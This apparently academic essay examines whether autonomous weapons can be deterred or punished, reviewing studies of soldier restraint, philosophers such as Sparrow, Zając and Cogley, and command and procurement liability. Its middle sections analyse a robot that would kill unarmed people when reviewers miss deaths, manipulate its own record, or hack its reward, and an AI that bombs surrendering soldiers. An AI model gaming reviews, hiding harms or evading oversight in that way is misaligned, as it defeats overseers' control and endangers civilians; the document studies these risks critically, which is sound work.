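The penalties in military law had not changed, so the improvement suggests that leaders can affect conduct without making punishment harsher. Fear of punishment may still have played a part, because soldiers have more reason to expect it when their comrades are more willing to report them. The study also had no untrained brigade for comparison. Frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a change in the fighting between the two surveys could explain some of the difference. The soldiers had also just heard from their own leaders what the right answers were, which may have influenced their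 responses.

Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, compared three American officer training programmes that teach different amounts of international humanitarian law (IHL). He surveyed 1,126 trainees at the start or end of their programme. The four-year programme at the US Military Academy at West Point teaches the most law. The other two are part-time training at civilian universities and a three-month officer course. One question asked whether trainees would "risk the safety of members of my unit" to limit civilian deaths from collateral damage.

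At the start, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their own unit first. The shorter programmes did little or nothing to change this, while West Point cadets at the end of their training put civilians first. Civilian students showed no such change over their time at university, so growing older is an unlikely explanation. But legal instruction is only part of the cadets' four years of army life at West Point. The result fits Terry and McQuinn's argument about identity at least as well as an argument for more hours of law.

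Bell then asked combat veterans about their leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan. Veterans said that West Point graduates enforced the law of armed conflict more often than other officers, though both groups enforced general rules about equally. West Point graduates also seemed to emphasise values and protecting civilians more, but these differences were too small to establish with this sample. The strongest relationship was between how much leaders told soldiers that protecting civilians was part of "who we are as American soldiers" and how much veterans said their units prioritised protecting civilians. Each veteran judged both the leader and the unit, so a soldier who admired his lieutenant may have remembered both favourably.

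Terry and McQuinn cite other work by Bell that uses conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan rather than soldiers' accounts of themselves. He found that US units committed less violence against civilians if their officers had received more intensive training in restraint, even after accounting for the officers' ability as combat leaders. This is the best evidence in this section that training affects conduct, though officers who choose a more demanding education may differ from other officers in ways the data don't record.

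Training can fail with the leaders who most influence the youngest soldiers. Bell and his co-authors report in Good Authority that these leaders, junior non-commissioned officers such as corporals, are more resistant to norms of restraint. Training can also leave soldiers with a dilemma. Joyce (2021) argues in *Mixed Messages* that American training teaches foreign armies both to respect human rights and to defer to civilian authority, and that soldiers are torn when the two conflict.

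### What self-report cannot show

Soldiers who say what they would do are predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions can be badly wrong. The Cove describes experiments that compared people's answers to hypothetical moral questions with their real decisions. People expected the rule against harming others to guide them strongly, but it had surprisingly little influence once they stood to gain. Australian officer cadets discovered something similar about themselves during a week-long exercise with little food or sleep, when instructors tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and the recordings shocked them afterwards.

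People also misjudge their own motives. In a version of the 2004 study published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard note that people who have followed a group deny it afterwards and say they were obeying orders. If so, surveys understate the influence of comrades. They may also understate fear, since a soldier would probably rather say honour restrained him than admit he feared prison. Crimes are even harder to count through surveys, because a soldier may not report one even on an anonymous form.

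A more basic problem is that restraints add up. With comrades and identity added to the expected punishment, a soldier refrains if

*p* × *S* + *R* + *I* > *G*,

where *R* is the respect he would lose among his comrades and *I* is the damage to his view of himself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is worth 5 and each of the three restraints is worth 2. Together they come to 6, and he refrains. Take away any one and the remaining 4 are not enough. If a researcher asks what stopped him, he could truthfully name any of the three. In a unit that admires the crime, *R* might be −2, and then the total is only 2. A ranking of influences from a survey therefore cannot show what would happen if an army removed one of them.

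### What a machine would lack besides fear

If comrades and identity restrain soldiers about as much as fear of a court-martial does, a substitute for punishment alone would replace only part of what restrains a soldier. A weapon without interests also has no comrades whose respect it could lose and no self-image to protect.

A soldier's own values matter most in situations the rules don't cover. If he has made the protection of civilians part of his identity, he may recognise that an attack is wrong even in a situation his instructors never mentioned. Designers would have to build some equivalent into a machine, and penalising it for breaking known rules would be enough only if the lesson carried over to unfamiliar cases.

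The machine also has no reason to cover for a guilty comrade, so not everything it lacks is a loss. It would compare badly with a soldier whose unit takes restraint seriously, but much better with a soldier in a unit where abuse is normal.

Using machines could also affect the soldiers who remain. In Bell's experiments, comrades' opinions helped turn soldiers against attacks that would kill civilians. If machines replace most of a unit, fewer people are left to object before the commander decides. Distance is also a concern in both Red Cross studies. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard write that killing from far away, or on a screen, bypasses the reluctance people feel at close range. Terry and McQuinn quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who warns that technologies that increase distance may weaken informal norms against violence. They include autonomous weapons among the developments that put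 states further from the battlefield.

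## Philosophical arguments on whether a machine can be punished or deterred

One premise of the case for treating a machine differently from a soldier is that fear of sanctions cannot restrain a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true, though it seems obvious to most people. The main reason is that they differ on whether a sanction has to hurt.

### The surrendering column

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft does this for its own reasons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. There was no malfunction or confusing order. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow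 asks whom to charge when there was no pilot.

He thinks a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility, he argues, treats them like vermin. He also gives a practical reason: if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and armies will fight more brutally.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless, but if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. The weapon also learns from experience, so it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

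Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the commander who launched the weapon if its autonomy goes beyond some degree. The case for punishing him is that armies already hold an officer responsible when his artillery shells land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, as a shell does not, the commander's orders influence the attack without determining it.

Sparrow grants that an intelligent weapon will probably have internal states that work like desires, and that frustrating them might serve as punishment. An army could dock the machine's wages if it earned any, confine it, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. He rejects all of these because he assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that moves other people. If the machine later proved innocent, its punishers would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A victim's grieving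 relative, for example, would not be satisfied to hear that the machine had "suffered" because it could no longer play chess online.

Sparrow doubts that machines will ever suffer in this sense. If they did, there would be little point in sending them to war instead of soldiers, because an army would have to mourn its machines as it mourns its soldiers. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be held responsible. He thought the weapons that existed in 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons, so his argument does not apply to them.

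### Does a sanction have to hurt?

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes a similar argument for a ban. It claims that a robot "could neither be deterred by condemnation" nor perceive or appreciate its punishment, and that commanders would usually escape liability too.

Some of Human Rights Watch's reasons are about courts. A robot could not have the intention that turns a harmful act into a crime, and international tribunals generally try only human beings. These points explain why a court could not convict a robot, but a threat might still influence it. The reason that bears on deterrence is that a machine could not suffer, or understand or learn from punishment. Human Rights Watch cites Sparrow for this point, so it adds little independent support.

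Its own account of deterrence also creates a difficulty. It quotes the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, who writes that deterrence is assumed to work because rational actors weigh the expected costs of a transgression against the expected benefits. This description doesn't mention pain, so a machine that compares costs and benefits seems to fit it at least as well as a frightened soldier does.

Sparrow writes in a footnote that retribution seems to require that the offender suffer, that rehabilitation may or may not, and that deterrence "also suggests" such a requirement. He does not argue separately for the point about deterrence, so his case that nobody can punish a machine is much better supported than the further claim that nobody can deter one.

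### Threatening the machine's task

In *Punishing Robots*, the philosopher Maciej Zając accepts that neither programmers nor commanders can fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does, and that a machine without feelings cannot suffer. But he thinks an army can get almost everything it wants from punishment by other means.

Retribution against a machine is impossible, but engineers can incapacitate a weapon by switching it off and rehabilitate it by retraining it. Some systems may be too opaque to repair, and engineers may have to retire them for good.

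Deterrence is the function he has to argue for. In people it always comes with unpleasant feelings, such as shame, loneliness or physical pain. Zając thinks a threat can work without them, because any useful weapon pursues some goal and avoids whatever makes the goal less likely. A commander who sets the goal can therefore make killing civilians costly to it. He illustrates this with orders to a robot that has to clear a house of armed opponents:

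- Clear the house without killing any unarmed people. A single unarmed death means failure, so a robot with no other purpose would never gain anything by causing one.
- Clear the house without killing more than three unarmed people. The robot can kill, but each death uses up part of its allowance and leaves less room for later mistakes.
- Clear the house, and if any unarmed people die, there is a 90% chance that the mission will count as a failure.

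The 90% order (Zając's 2b) needs a robot with a slightly different goal. The goal must be to have a human reviewer declare the mission a success, much as a dog may care more about praise than about fetching the ball.

Suppose killing an unarmed person would give the robot a 90% chance of clearing the house. The reviewer would let that success stand only one time in ten, so killing gives the robot a 9% chance of a declared success (0.9 × 0.1). If its chance without killing anyone is higher than 9%, it does better not to kill. Zając puts the threshold at 10%, which is the result when killing makes clearing the house certain.

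The simple model of deterrence, in which a threat works if *p* × *S* > *G*, applies to a machine in a limited sense. *p* is the probability of punishment, and *G* is the extra chance of success that the killing brings. *S* is the success the robot would lose if punished, although it would not feel the loss.

### When nobody finds the body

Zając assumes that the reviewer knows about every death, but his calculation can be extended to cases where some go undetected, again with invented numbers. If reviewers detect only 20% of such deaths, the chance that a killing leads to a verdict of failure falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Killing is then worth 0.9 × 0.82, or 73.8%, so a robot with a 50% chance of success by restraint would kill.

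| Deaths that reviewers detect | Chance of a failure verdict after a killing | Value of killing | Better option if restraint offers 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 9% | Restraint |
| 60% | 54% | 41.4% | Restraint |
| 40% | 36% | 57.6% | Killing |
| 20% | 18% | 73.8% | Killing |

In this example the threat stops working when reviewers detect fewer than about half of the deaths. The same problem arises with soldiers, because punishment is less likely when their comrades stay silent. A robot could help by recording everything it does, but if its goal is a favourable verdict, it also does better when deaths go unrecorded.

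Zając mentions a related danger, that a machine might hack its own reward, which researchers call wire-heading. He doubts this would be serious at the level of sophistication he has in mind. His doubt is hard to accept, because his robot has to understand that its success depends on a reviewer's verdict, and a machine that understands this may also be able to work out that the verdict depends on what the reviewer sees.

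The order has another problem, which he does not discuss. The 90% penalty applies if *any* unarmed people die, so it is the same for one death as for twelve. Once the robot has killed one person, even by mistake, the order gives it no reason to spare the next. A commander who noticed this could fix it by making the penalty rise with each death. The threat is also weakest on the hardest missions. If restraint offers only a 5% chance of success, killing is still the better option at 9%, even when reviewers detect every death.

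Zając raises a problem with the allowance of three deaths. Imagine a house with four rooms and three civilians in each. The robot clears three rooms without killing a civilian. It can then throw grenades into the last room, because three deaths are still within its allowance. This would be wanton, since the robot has just shown that it can clear a room without killing civilians.

His remedy is a human supervisor who resets the orders during the mission, for example by cutting the allowance to zero before the last room. Sparrow expects armies to give up such supervision, because fighting may become too fast for people to follow and the enemy will attack the communication links. Zając replies that a robot with this flaw might still be the best option available. He may be right, but the threat would still work as intended only while a supervisor keeps adjusting it.

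All these orders also assume that the robot can tell an armed person from an unarmed one. Zając expects the first autonomous weapons to be too crude to do this. He writes that such weapons can no more be deterred than grenades can, and that the commanders who use them bear the full blame for what happens.

### Prevention, conditioning and deterrence

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "deterrence" for different things. Designers *prevent* an act when they remove it from the machine's options. Trainers *condition* a machine when past penalties have changed how it behaves now. A threat *deters* a machine only if its calculation includes a future penalty when it selects an action.

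One way to distinguish deterrence from design limits and conditioning is to remove the threat of punishment and change nothing else. Suppose the robot learns that the reviewer has gone home and nobody will check the house. If its designers have excluded killing unarmed people, its behavior doesn't change. If trainers have conditioned it to avoid such killings, it keeps avoiding them, at least until further training alters the habit. If only the threat was holding it back, it recalculates and may kill them.

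A locked armoury prevents a soldier from using a weapon, drill conditions him, and the prospect of a court-martial may deter him. But no army can exclude an act from a soldier's choices as completely as an engineer might from a machine's. The numerical penalties that engineers use to train a system are a form of conditioning. They would amount to deterrence only if the trained system went on to predict future penalties and act on its predictions.

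The 90% order counts as deterrence under this test, so Zając is right that a machine does not need feelings to respond to a threat. But the test also shows why an army might not want to rely on deterrence, which is the only one of the three that stops working as soon as the machine calculates that nobody will find out. The other two also have weaknesses, since designers can exclude only what they can describe in advance, and conditioning may not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

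### Is the threat only a roundabout form of design?

The commander gave the robot the goal that he now threatens to thwart. If the robot maximises its expected success, threatening it with a 90% chance of failure when an unarmed person dies has the same effect as telling it that a mission with such a death is worth a tenth as much as one without. The commander could have written that number into the robot's objectives and done without the reviewer. When he threatens a soldier with prison, by contrast, he relies on a desire for freedom that the soldier had long before he enlisted.

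The threat of punishment might still work on a machine whose goals were given to it. Armies also try to give soldiers new goals, as the Australian Army did when it added respect to its official values. The origin of a goal makes no difference to whether someone can threaten it. A man who learned to love money from his parents, for example, still minds paying a fine.

The objection is stronger as an argument that the threat of punishment is usually unnecessary. Anyone who can give a machine the goal of pleasing a reviewer can probably also give it the goal of not killing unarmed people, and that goal would apply even if no reviewer learned of the killing. A threat would still be useful if designers could not define a violation in advance but a reviewer could recognise one afterwards, as may be the case when an attack causes too much civilian harm for its military value. A threat could also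 help a commander who can change the robot's orders but not its software.

The objection also exposes a tension in Zając's position. He agrees with Sparrow that commanders do not control a truly autonomous weapon well enough to answer for it. Yet his threats work only as long as commanders can set and reset the weapon's goals, which is more control than Sparrow thinks they have. If the weapon can instead revise its own goals, as Sparrow imagines, it may stop pursuing the reviewer's approval, and the threat would then no longer deter it. Zając's reply therefore works best for weapons whose goals commanders control, where Sparrow's problem is smallest. Zając himself writes that if a robot's attacks are disproportionate, the people who drafted its rules of engagement are to blame.

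Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, treat the matter as one of design. They suggest that the important distinction is between systems that choose their own ends and systems whose ends programmers have fixed. The second kind, in their view, is an engineered product, like a bridge. Public authorities set how reliable it must be, which they call its tolerance level. Engineers must build it to that level, and commanders must use it only in the conditions it was built for. If a non-combatant dies because one of these people failed to do their part, that person is to blame.

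Sometimes a robot will kill the wrong person even though everyone has done their part. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame in such cases, just as nobody is to blame when a once-in-300-years rainstorm destroys a properly built bridge. They attach two conditions: the robot must put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. If an all-human force would kill ten non-combatants in an operation and a force with robots would kill six, the robots meet the first condition. They still fail the second if engineers could feasibly have reduced the number to four.

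Simpson and Müller also reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and gave them weapons, and Simpson and Müller consider him and his lieutenants clearly responsible for the killings that followed. On their view, people who arm an agent that is not competent to use weapons are responsible for the results. This answers Sparrow well when an army deploys a weapon recklessly, but less well when the army tested the weapon thoroughly and had every reason to trust it. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to a type of weapon that typically kills without anyone being to blame.

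### Machine guilt

The philosopher Zac Cogley objects that Simpson and Müller's reply covers only robots much less autonomous than the ones Sparrow has in mind. He argues in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (The Gradient) that future military robots could themselves deserve blame, even if they feel nothing.

He argues that a useful robot working among people will have to learn, because they behave too unpredictably for it to rely on fixed rules, and that it will sometimes make mistakes. People learn how to act in unfamiliar situations partly from other people's criticism, so the robot should also be able to interpret blame and respond to it.

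Cogley calls the internal state that would make this possible "machine guilt". The robot must be able to represent that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations must change how it rates possible actions in future. Human guilt does something similar but also hurts. Cogley sees no need for the robot's version to hurt, and notes that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues have already built a rudimentary system that uses guilt.

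Cogley then returns to Sparrow's example of the robot that bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. He supposes that the robot did so because enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and attacked the unit that accepted it. When its commanders tell it that the bombing was wrong, the robot acknowledges this and changes how it rates attacks on people who surrender. In Cogley's view, someone deserves blame when blame can serve its proper functions, which include marking the act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. By this standard, the robot deserves blame.

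Cogley accepts that treatment that harms nobody may not strictly count as punishment, so he marks the robot's version with an asterisk. It might mean disabling or destroying the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. This could still teach other robots, restore trust and show the victims' side that the act was wrong. If the only thing missing is the satisfaction of seeing the offender in pain, he thinks that is a reason to distrust the satisfaction.

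Machine guilt is mostly conditioning, because it changes the robot after it has bombed a column. It could still be valuable, because engineers could copy the corrected software to every robot of the same type, whereas one soldier's remorse does not automatically pass to his battalion. But engineers can copy software without anyone punishing a robot. Cogley sees this difficulty and asks why engineers should not build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. He answers that it depends on how closely people want the practice to resemble human punishment, which implies that punishment is optional and correction is enough for practical purposes.

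A capacity for correction also may not be enough to make a machine deserve blame or punishment. A spam filter changes its behaviour when a user marks a message as junk, but nobody thinks the filter deserved blame for letting the message through. Cogley could reply that his robot, unlike the filter, represents some things as morally wrong and acts on intentions. This may convince readers who already think of blame in terms of what it accomplishes. It will not convince those who agree with Sparrow that an offender must be capable of being wronged by an unjust punishment, because Cogley's robot, by design, cannot be wronged in this way.

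### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that robots will create a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody deserves it. When people suffer harm, he says, they look for a culpable wrongdoer, and robots will cause more harm as they do more. But the robots will lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and as they become more autonomous, their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it.

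The psychological premise has some support. Danaher cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley in which people matched punishment to the offender's blameworthiness, even when they said they favoured deterrence. He also points to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when the public was not satisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

Unlike Sparrow, Danaher writes about everyday robots and does not object to their use. He concedes that a strict believer in retribution need not see a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. But he worries that people who cannot find anyone to blame may pick a scapegoat or lose respect for the legal system. He adds that the gap could help those who want to base punishment on something other than retribution.

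One reply is that people might be content to blame the robot. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by the experimenters, wrongly told participants that they had lost a game. Afterwards 65% held the robot accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. But annoyance over a game is weak evidence of how someone would feel about a robot that had killed her son. People tend to blame robots that look human, but Danaher doubts that makers of military drones would have much reason to make them look that way. He also warns that companies could avoid blame by designing robots to attract it, and that people who blamed such robots would have been tricked into thinking they had found the right target.

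In war, the people looking for someone to blame are often on the other side. Human Rights Watch argues that identifying individual offenders helps avoid collective blame, which can lead to revenge and make reconciliation harder. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that many fighters excused their own violations by pointing to the enemy's crimes. If a machine kills civilians and nobody is held responsible, the victims' relatives may blame the whole army or nation. A retribution gap could then lead to more unlawful killing, even if retribution has no value in itself. This is plausible, but none of these writers offers evidence of how large the effect would be.

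### If only prevention matters, and if desert matters

The robot's inability to suffer or understand its punishment does not matter to someone who cares only about reducing unlawful killing. A commander can switch the robot off, engineers can correct it, and threatening its goal can sometimes change its behaviour. On this view, the serious objections are that reviewers will miss deaths, that the robot may manipulate its record, and that supervisors may lose contact with it. Each objection is a reason to prefer prevention to threats where designers can define the conduct they want to exclude. Danaher's retribution gap matters on this view only if it leads to scapegoating, revenge or contempt for the law.

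Zając admits that his substitutes leave something out for anyone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to. He replies that sparing people from death and injury matters more than retribution, and that a blanket objection fails if even one type of weapon spares people in one kind of use. He points out that states routinely give up retribution to secure lasting peace, as when the Allies gave Emperor Hirohito of Japan immunity after the Second World War.

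The comparison is imperfect because the Allies could have tried Hirohito and decided not to, while an army that uses Sparrow's weapon may have nobody to try. By Danaher's reasoning, though, a strict retributivist has more to object to in Hirohito's case, because a person who may have deserved punishment escaped it. If the robot deserves nothing and every human involved acted properly, nobody has escaped deserved punishment. Desert is a reason not to use the weapon mainly when somebody was at fault and the weapon's autonomy makes that hard to prove, or when the army punishes an officer who was not at fault.

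Sparrow's claim about respect does not depend on which view of punishment is right, because it is about what an army owes the people it kills. Cogley thinks an army can meet this obligation by building robots that deserve blame and then punishing them. But the victims' relatives could fairly reply that they wanted an answer from the people who sent the robot. Sparrow asks only that someone accept responsibility for a death or be capable of being held responsible, and a commander could accept it before launch. Sparrow objects that this would be unfair to a commander who cannot control what the weapon does. It is less unfair if the commander knew the weapon's limits and was free not to use it.

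## Legal analysis: moving the threat of punishment to commanders and procurement officials

If threatening a machine is pointless or unreliable, a state can still threaten the people who send it. Military law already punishes superiors for crimes that others committed, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine can apply to a commander whose weapon chose its own target. Corn proposes extending the doctrine to the officials who approve such weapons.

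### What a prosecutor has to prove

Lawyers usually trace the modern doctrine to the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general who commanded in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. He was charged with failing to control them, not with ordering the killings, and an American military commission sentenced him to death. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, holding that a commander must take the measures within his power to keep his troops from violating the law of war. Corn considers this decision the first statement of the theory that commanders answer for crimes they "should have known" would occur, and notes that it has been controversial ever since.

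Two later treaties set out the elements: Additional Protocol I of 1977, and the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court.

| Element | Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87 | Rome Statute, Article 28 (military commanders) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Superior and subordinate; Article 87 adds other persons under the commander's control | Forces under the commander's effective command or authority, and control |
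| Knowledge | Knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that a breach was happening or coming | Knew or, in the circumstances, should have known |
| Failure | Did not take all feasible measures within his power to prevent or repress the breach | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or refer them for prosecution |

The difference between the two knowledge standards can decide a case. Under the Protocol, a commander risks punishment if a sergeant has told him that the platoon beat prisoners last week, but probably does not if he has heard nothing. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor can also ask why he had heard nothing. Human Rights Watch applies a test close to the Protocol's, which requires that the commander received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

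Article 28 is more lenient towards civilian superiors than towards military commanders. Civilians are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Many procurement officials are civilians, so copying this rule into a procurement law would make convictions rare.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Each element of the doctrine was written for people. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* argues that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that control over a weapon differs from control over a subordinate. It also points out that a subordinate can himself be punished only if he has committed a complete crime.

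Human Rights Watch also argues that a robot cannot have criminal intent, so it commits no crime that its commander could have prevented. This is the most serious obstacle because neither better technology nor closer supervision would remove it.

The legal scholar Jens Ohlin thinks courts could overcome this problem. As Dickinson (2018) explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Ohlin draws on the Nuremberg trials, which often concerned crimes committed through a bureaucracy. In his view, leaders were responsible because they controlled the organisation, whatever the person at the bottom of it intended. Ohlin compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy whose staff have some discretion. Dickinson doubts that the comparison holds, because people often lack meaningful control over complex weapons even when they formally supervise them. Ohlin also accepts that the commander must have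 been at least reckless.

Human Rights Watch asks whether a commander whose robot mistakes a civilian for a fighter is on notice about that robot only, or about every robot with the same software. It also asks whether such a mistake warns him that the robot may misjudge how much civilian harm an attack justifies. There is a good case that he is on notice about every robot with the same software, because a fault in shared code is evidence about every copy, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence about the soldier beside him. A commander could therefore be on notice about a whole fleet of machines much sooner than about a battalion, provided that somebody reports the original mistake.

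Before that report arrives, perhaps nobody is liable for a robot's unlawful attack. A soldier who commits a crime without warning can still go to prison for it, but Human Rights Watch argues that a robot could repeat unlawful attacks before anyone had a duty to stop it.

Commanders have a duty to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but punishing a robot would achieve little. Prevention is also difficult if the robot attacks faster than a person can react or the communication link fails. Human Rights Watch concludes that a commander would not be responsible for anything the robot did while the commander had no effective control over it.

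### Treating the weapon as a weapon

Several of these problems disappear if a court treats the robot as a weapon, like artillery, rather than as a subordinate, and asks whether the commander is directly guilty of an unlawful attack. Human Rights Watch thinks he would be guilty only if he deployed the robot intending to commit a crime. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Dickinson summarises, reads the law more broadly. She argues that most war crimes must be wilful, but that recklessness can count as wilful.

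A commander might know from test reports that his weapon mistakes one farm vehicle in twenty for a military one, and still send it into farmland at harvest time. He does not want to kill farmers, so a court that requires intent would acquit him, but a court that accepts recklessness could convict him. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Much of the supposed gap in accountability therefore depends on which court hears the case.

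Some of the accountability gap remains under any interpretation. Crootof's hard case is a serious violation that nobody intended or recklessly risked, and she does not want to make mere negligence a war crime. Bo, replying to an article by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, disputes the idea that mistakes in war, with or without artificial intelligence, will always leave gaps in accountability.

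*Command Responsibility* (2021) instead proposes changing the weapon to fit the doctrine. Designers would build autonomous weapons so that commanders can understand their capabilities and limits, restrict at least the time and place in which they operate, and investigate the causes of unexpected actions. A commander with these powers would have much less excuse for not knowing about harm or not preventing it. This would make recklessness easier to prove, though it would not create the missing crime.

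### Corn's case for procurement responsibility

Corn compares an autonomous weapon to a replacement soldier whom the field commander has had no chance to shape. Because the decisive influence on the weapon comes during development and procurement, he thinks criminal liability should move to those stages too.

He divides the doctrine into two theories. The first treats a commander who shares the criminal purpose and assists the crime as an ordinary accomplice, which causes no difficulty. He wants to extend the second, which punishes commanders for foreseeable violations even when they did not share the purpose. He argues that it gives them a strong reason to train their soldiers and to notice and respond to early misconduct. In his view, the person who buys an autonomous weapon needs the same incentive.

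Under procurement responsibility, a court would hold the official who approved a weapon liable if the weapon's own conduct violated the law of armed conflict and the approval process was objectively insufficient to ensure compliance. Corn applies this liability to the decision-maker, not to technicians or legal advisers. A field commander who deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime would still be guilty, as he would be with a rifle.

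The approval process would begin with a precise statement of the weapon's task and purpose, such as disabling enemy surveillance equipment or attacking ground forces in a populated area. The armed forces would then set national standards of compliance for that task, and a legal review would check the weapon against them. These steps are meant to prevent violations, but they would also help a prosecutor identify who was responsible for one. If a weapon approved for use at sea was sent into a city, the official who approved it could show that someone else had made that decision. An official who had approved it for use in cities could not claim to have been unaware that civilians would be there.

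Corn wants more confidence in the weapon than armies require in a soldier. He argues that a soldier's defects can stay hidden until the soldier kills somebody, whereas experts should be able to debug software. The commander also cannot correct the weapon later. The claim about debugging is weaker for systems that learn from large amounts of data. Dickinson cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who warns that such systems process information so differently from people that their classifications are hard to predict. Engineers can still test a machine thousands of times in situations where an army could never test a recruit.

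Corn concedes that the existing doctrine "will not support the weight" of his proposal. It depends on a superior's authority over the people who commit the crimes, and procurement officials rarely command anyone. He answers that the reason for the doctrine still applies, which is to put the threat of punishment on whoever is best placed to prevent the violation. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, agree that the theory of command responsibility will have to shift. New criminal laws do not normally apply to past conduct, so a new offence would cover only officials who approved weapons after a state had enacted it.

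One of Corn's examples suggests that he moves too much of the liability to procurement officials. The Phalanx gun is safe mainly because navies choose to use it at sea. Commanders would also choose where to use most autonomous weapons. If a state threatened only the official who bought the weapon, an officer who carelessly sent it to the wrong place would have less to fear than he does now.

### What is objectively foreseeable?

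Suppose a weapon mistakes an irrigation pump for a rocket launcher and kills a family. Everyone in the defence ministry knew that the weapon would eventually misidentify something, but no one foresaw this particular mistake. Whether the failure was foreseeable depends on how specifically the court describes it. If the description is very general, officials are liable for every error, but if it is very specific, none of them are liable.

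The problem gets worse when a weapon is used many times, because the official can then be nearly certain that it will sometimes attack the wrong target. If it does so once in 10,000 engagements and an army uses it 50,000 times, it will make about five wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is more than 99%. Scharre, in Dickinson's account, calls even very unlikely failures "effectively inevitable" when armies operate complex systems in high-risk environments. Yet approving the weapon might still be right if soldiers would have made fifty such mistakes.

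Corn's question, whether the process was adequate, is a better test than foreseeability alone. A court could ask whether the trials had included farm equipment and, if not, whether the official knew and how much it would have cost to include it. Courts already ask these questions about bridges and medicines.

But the answer depends on a standard, and under Corn's scheme the state that wants the weapon writes it. An official who met every requirement of a lax procedure would have a strong defence. The word "objectively" is presumably meant to let a court find the procedure itself inadequate. Judges might hesitate to do so, since Human Rights Watch already expects judges who know little about robotics to hesitate before rejecting a commander's claim that he could not have foreseen what happened.

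### Can a threat work years in advance?

In some ways officials are easier to deter than soldiers. They have months to decide, can consult lawyers and are not under fire, so Corn's doubt about threatening soldiers with punishment in extreme situations does not apply to them. Jo and Simmons's findings on the International Criminal Court also suggest that prosecution is more likely to influence leaders who can weigh the risk over time.

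However, the official who approves a weapon will be punished only if several things happen in turn. If, to use invented figures, there is a 40% chance that the weapon will cause a serious violation that someone documents, a 25% chance that investigators will then trace it to a fault that proper testing would have caught, and a 10% chance that a prosecutor will then win a conviction against the official, his overall chance of punishment is 1%. If prison has a severity of 100, the expected punishment is 1. An official who gains 5 on the same scale by approving the weapon on schedule, instead of ordering another year of tests, will approve it. If he expects to retire before any trial and gives a distant penalty half its weight, the expected punishment falls to 0.5.

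The chance of conviction may be even lower in practice. Procurement programmes last for years, and several people may hold the same post in that time. If engineers update the software after approval, the defendant can say that the weapon that killed was no longer the one he approved. *A Moral Bind?* argues that incentives along the chain of command often undermine schemes for assigning responsibility. The superiors who would have to start an investigation may have supported the same weapon.

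A state could shorten the chain by naming one approving official for each version of the software and keeping the test records. But a severe threat of punishment might lead some officials to reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because nobody prosecutes them for the deaths it would have prevented. Others might protect themselves by spreading the decision across a committee.

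### Programmers and manufacturers

Corn's proposal does not cover technicians, and Human Rights Watch doubts that courts could hold them responsible anyway. A programmer who deliberately made a robot kill civilians would be guilty, but in other cases the programmer would usually have neither intended nor foreseen the attack. Many people write the software and someone else gives the robot its mission, so each can blame the others.

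Civil courts accept lower standards of fault, but American law limits victims' claims in other ways. The US government is immune from claims that concern policy choices or combat activities, or that arise in foreign countries. After the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the combat exception barred claims by passengers' heirs against the United States. The maker of the ship's air-defence weapon was also immune.

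A contractor is also generally protected if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. This rule encourages manufacturers to report known faults, but it leaves responsibility for the design with the official who wrote the specifications, who is also hard to sue.

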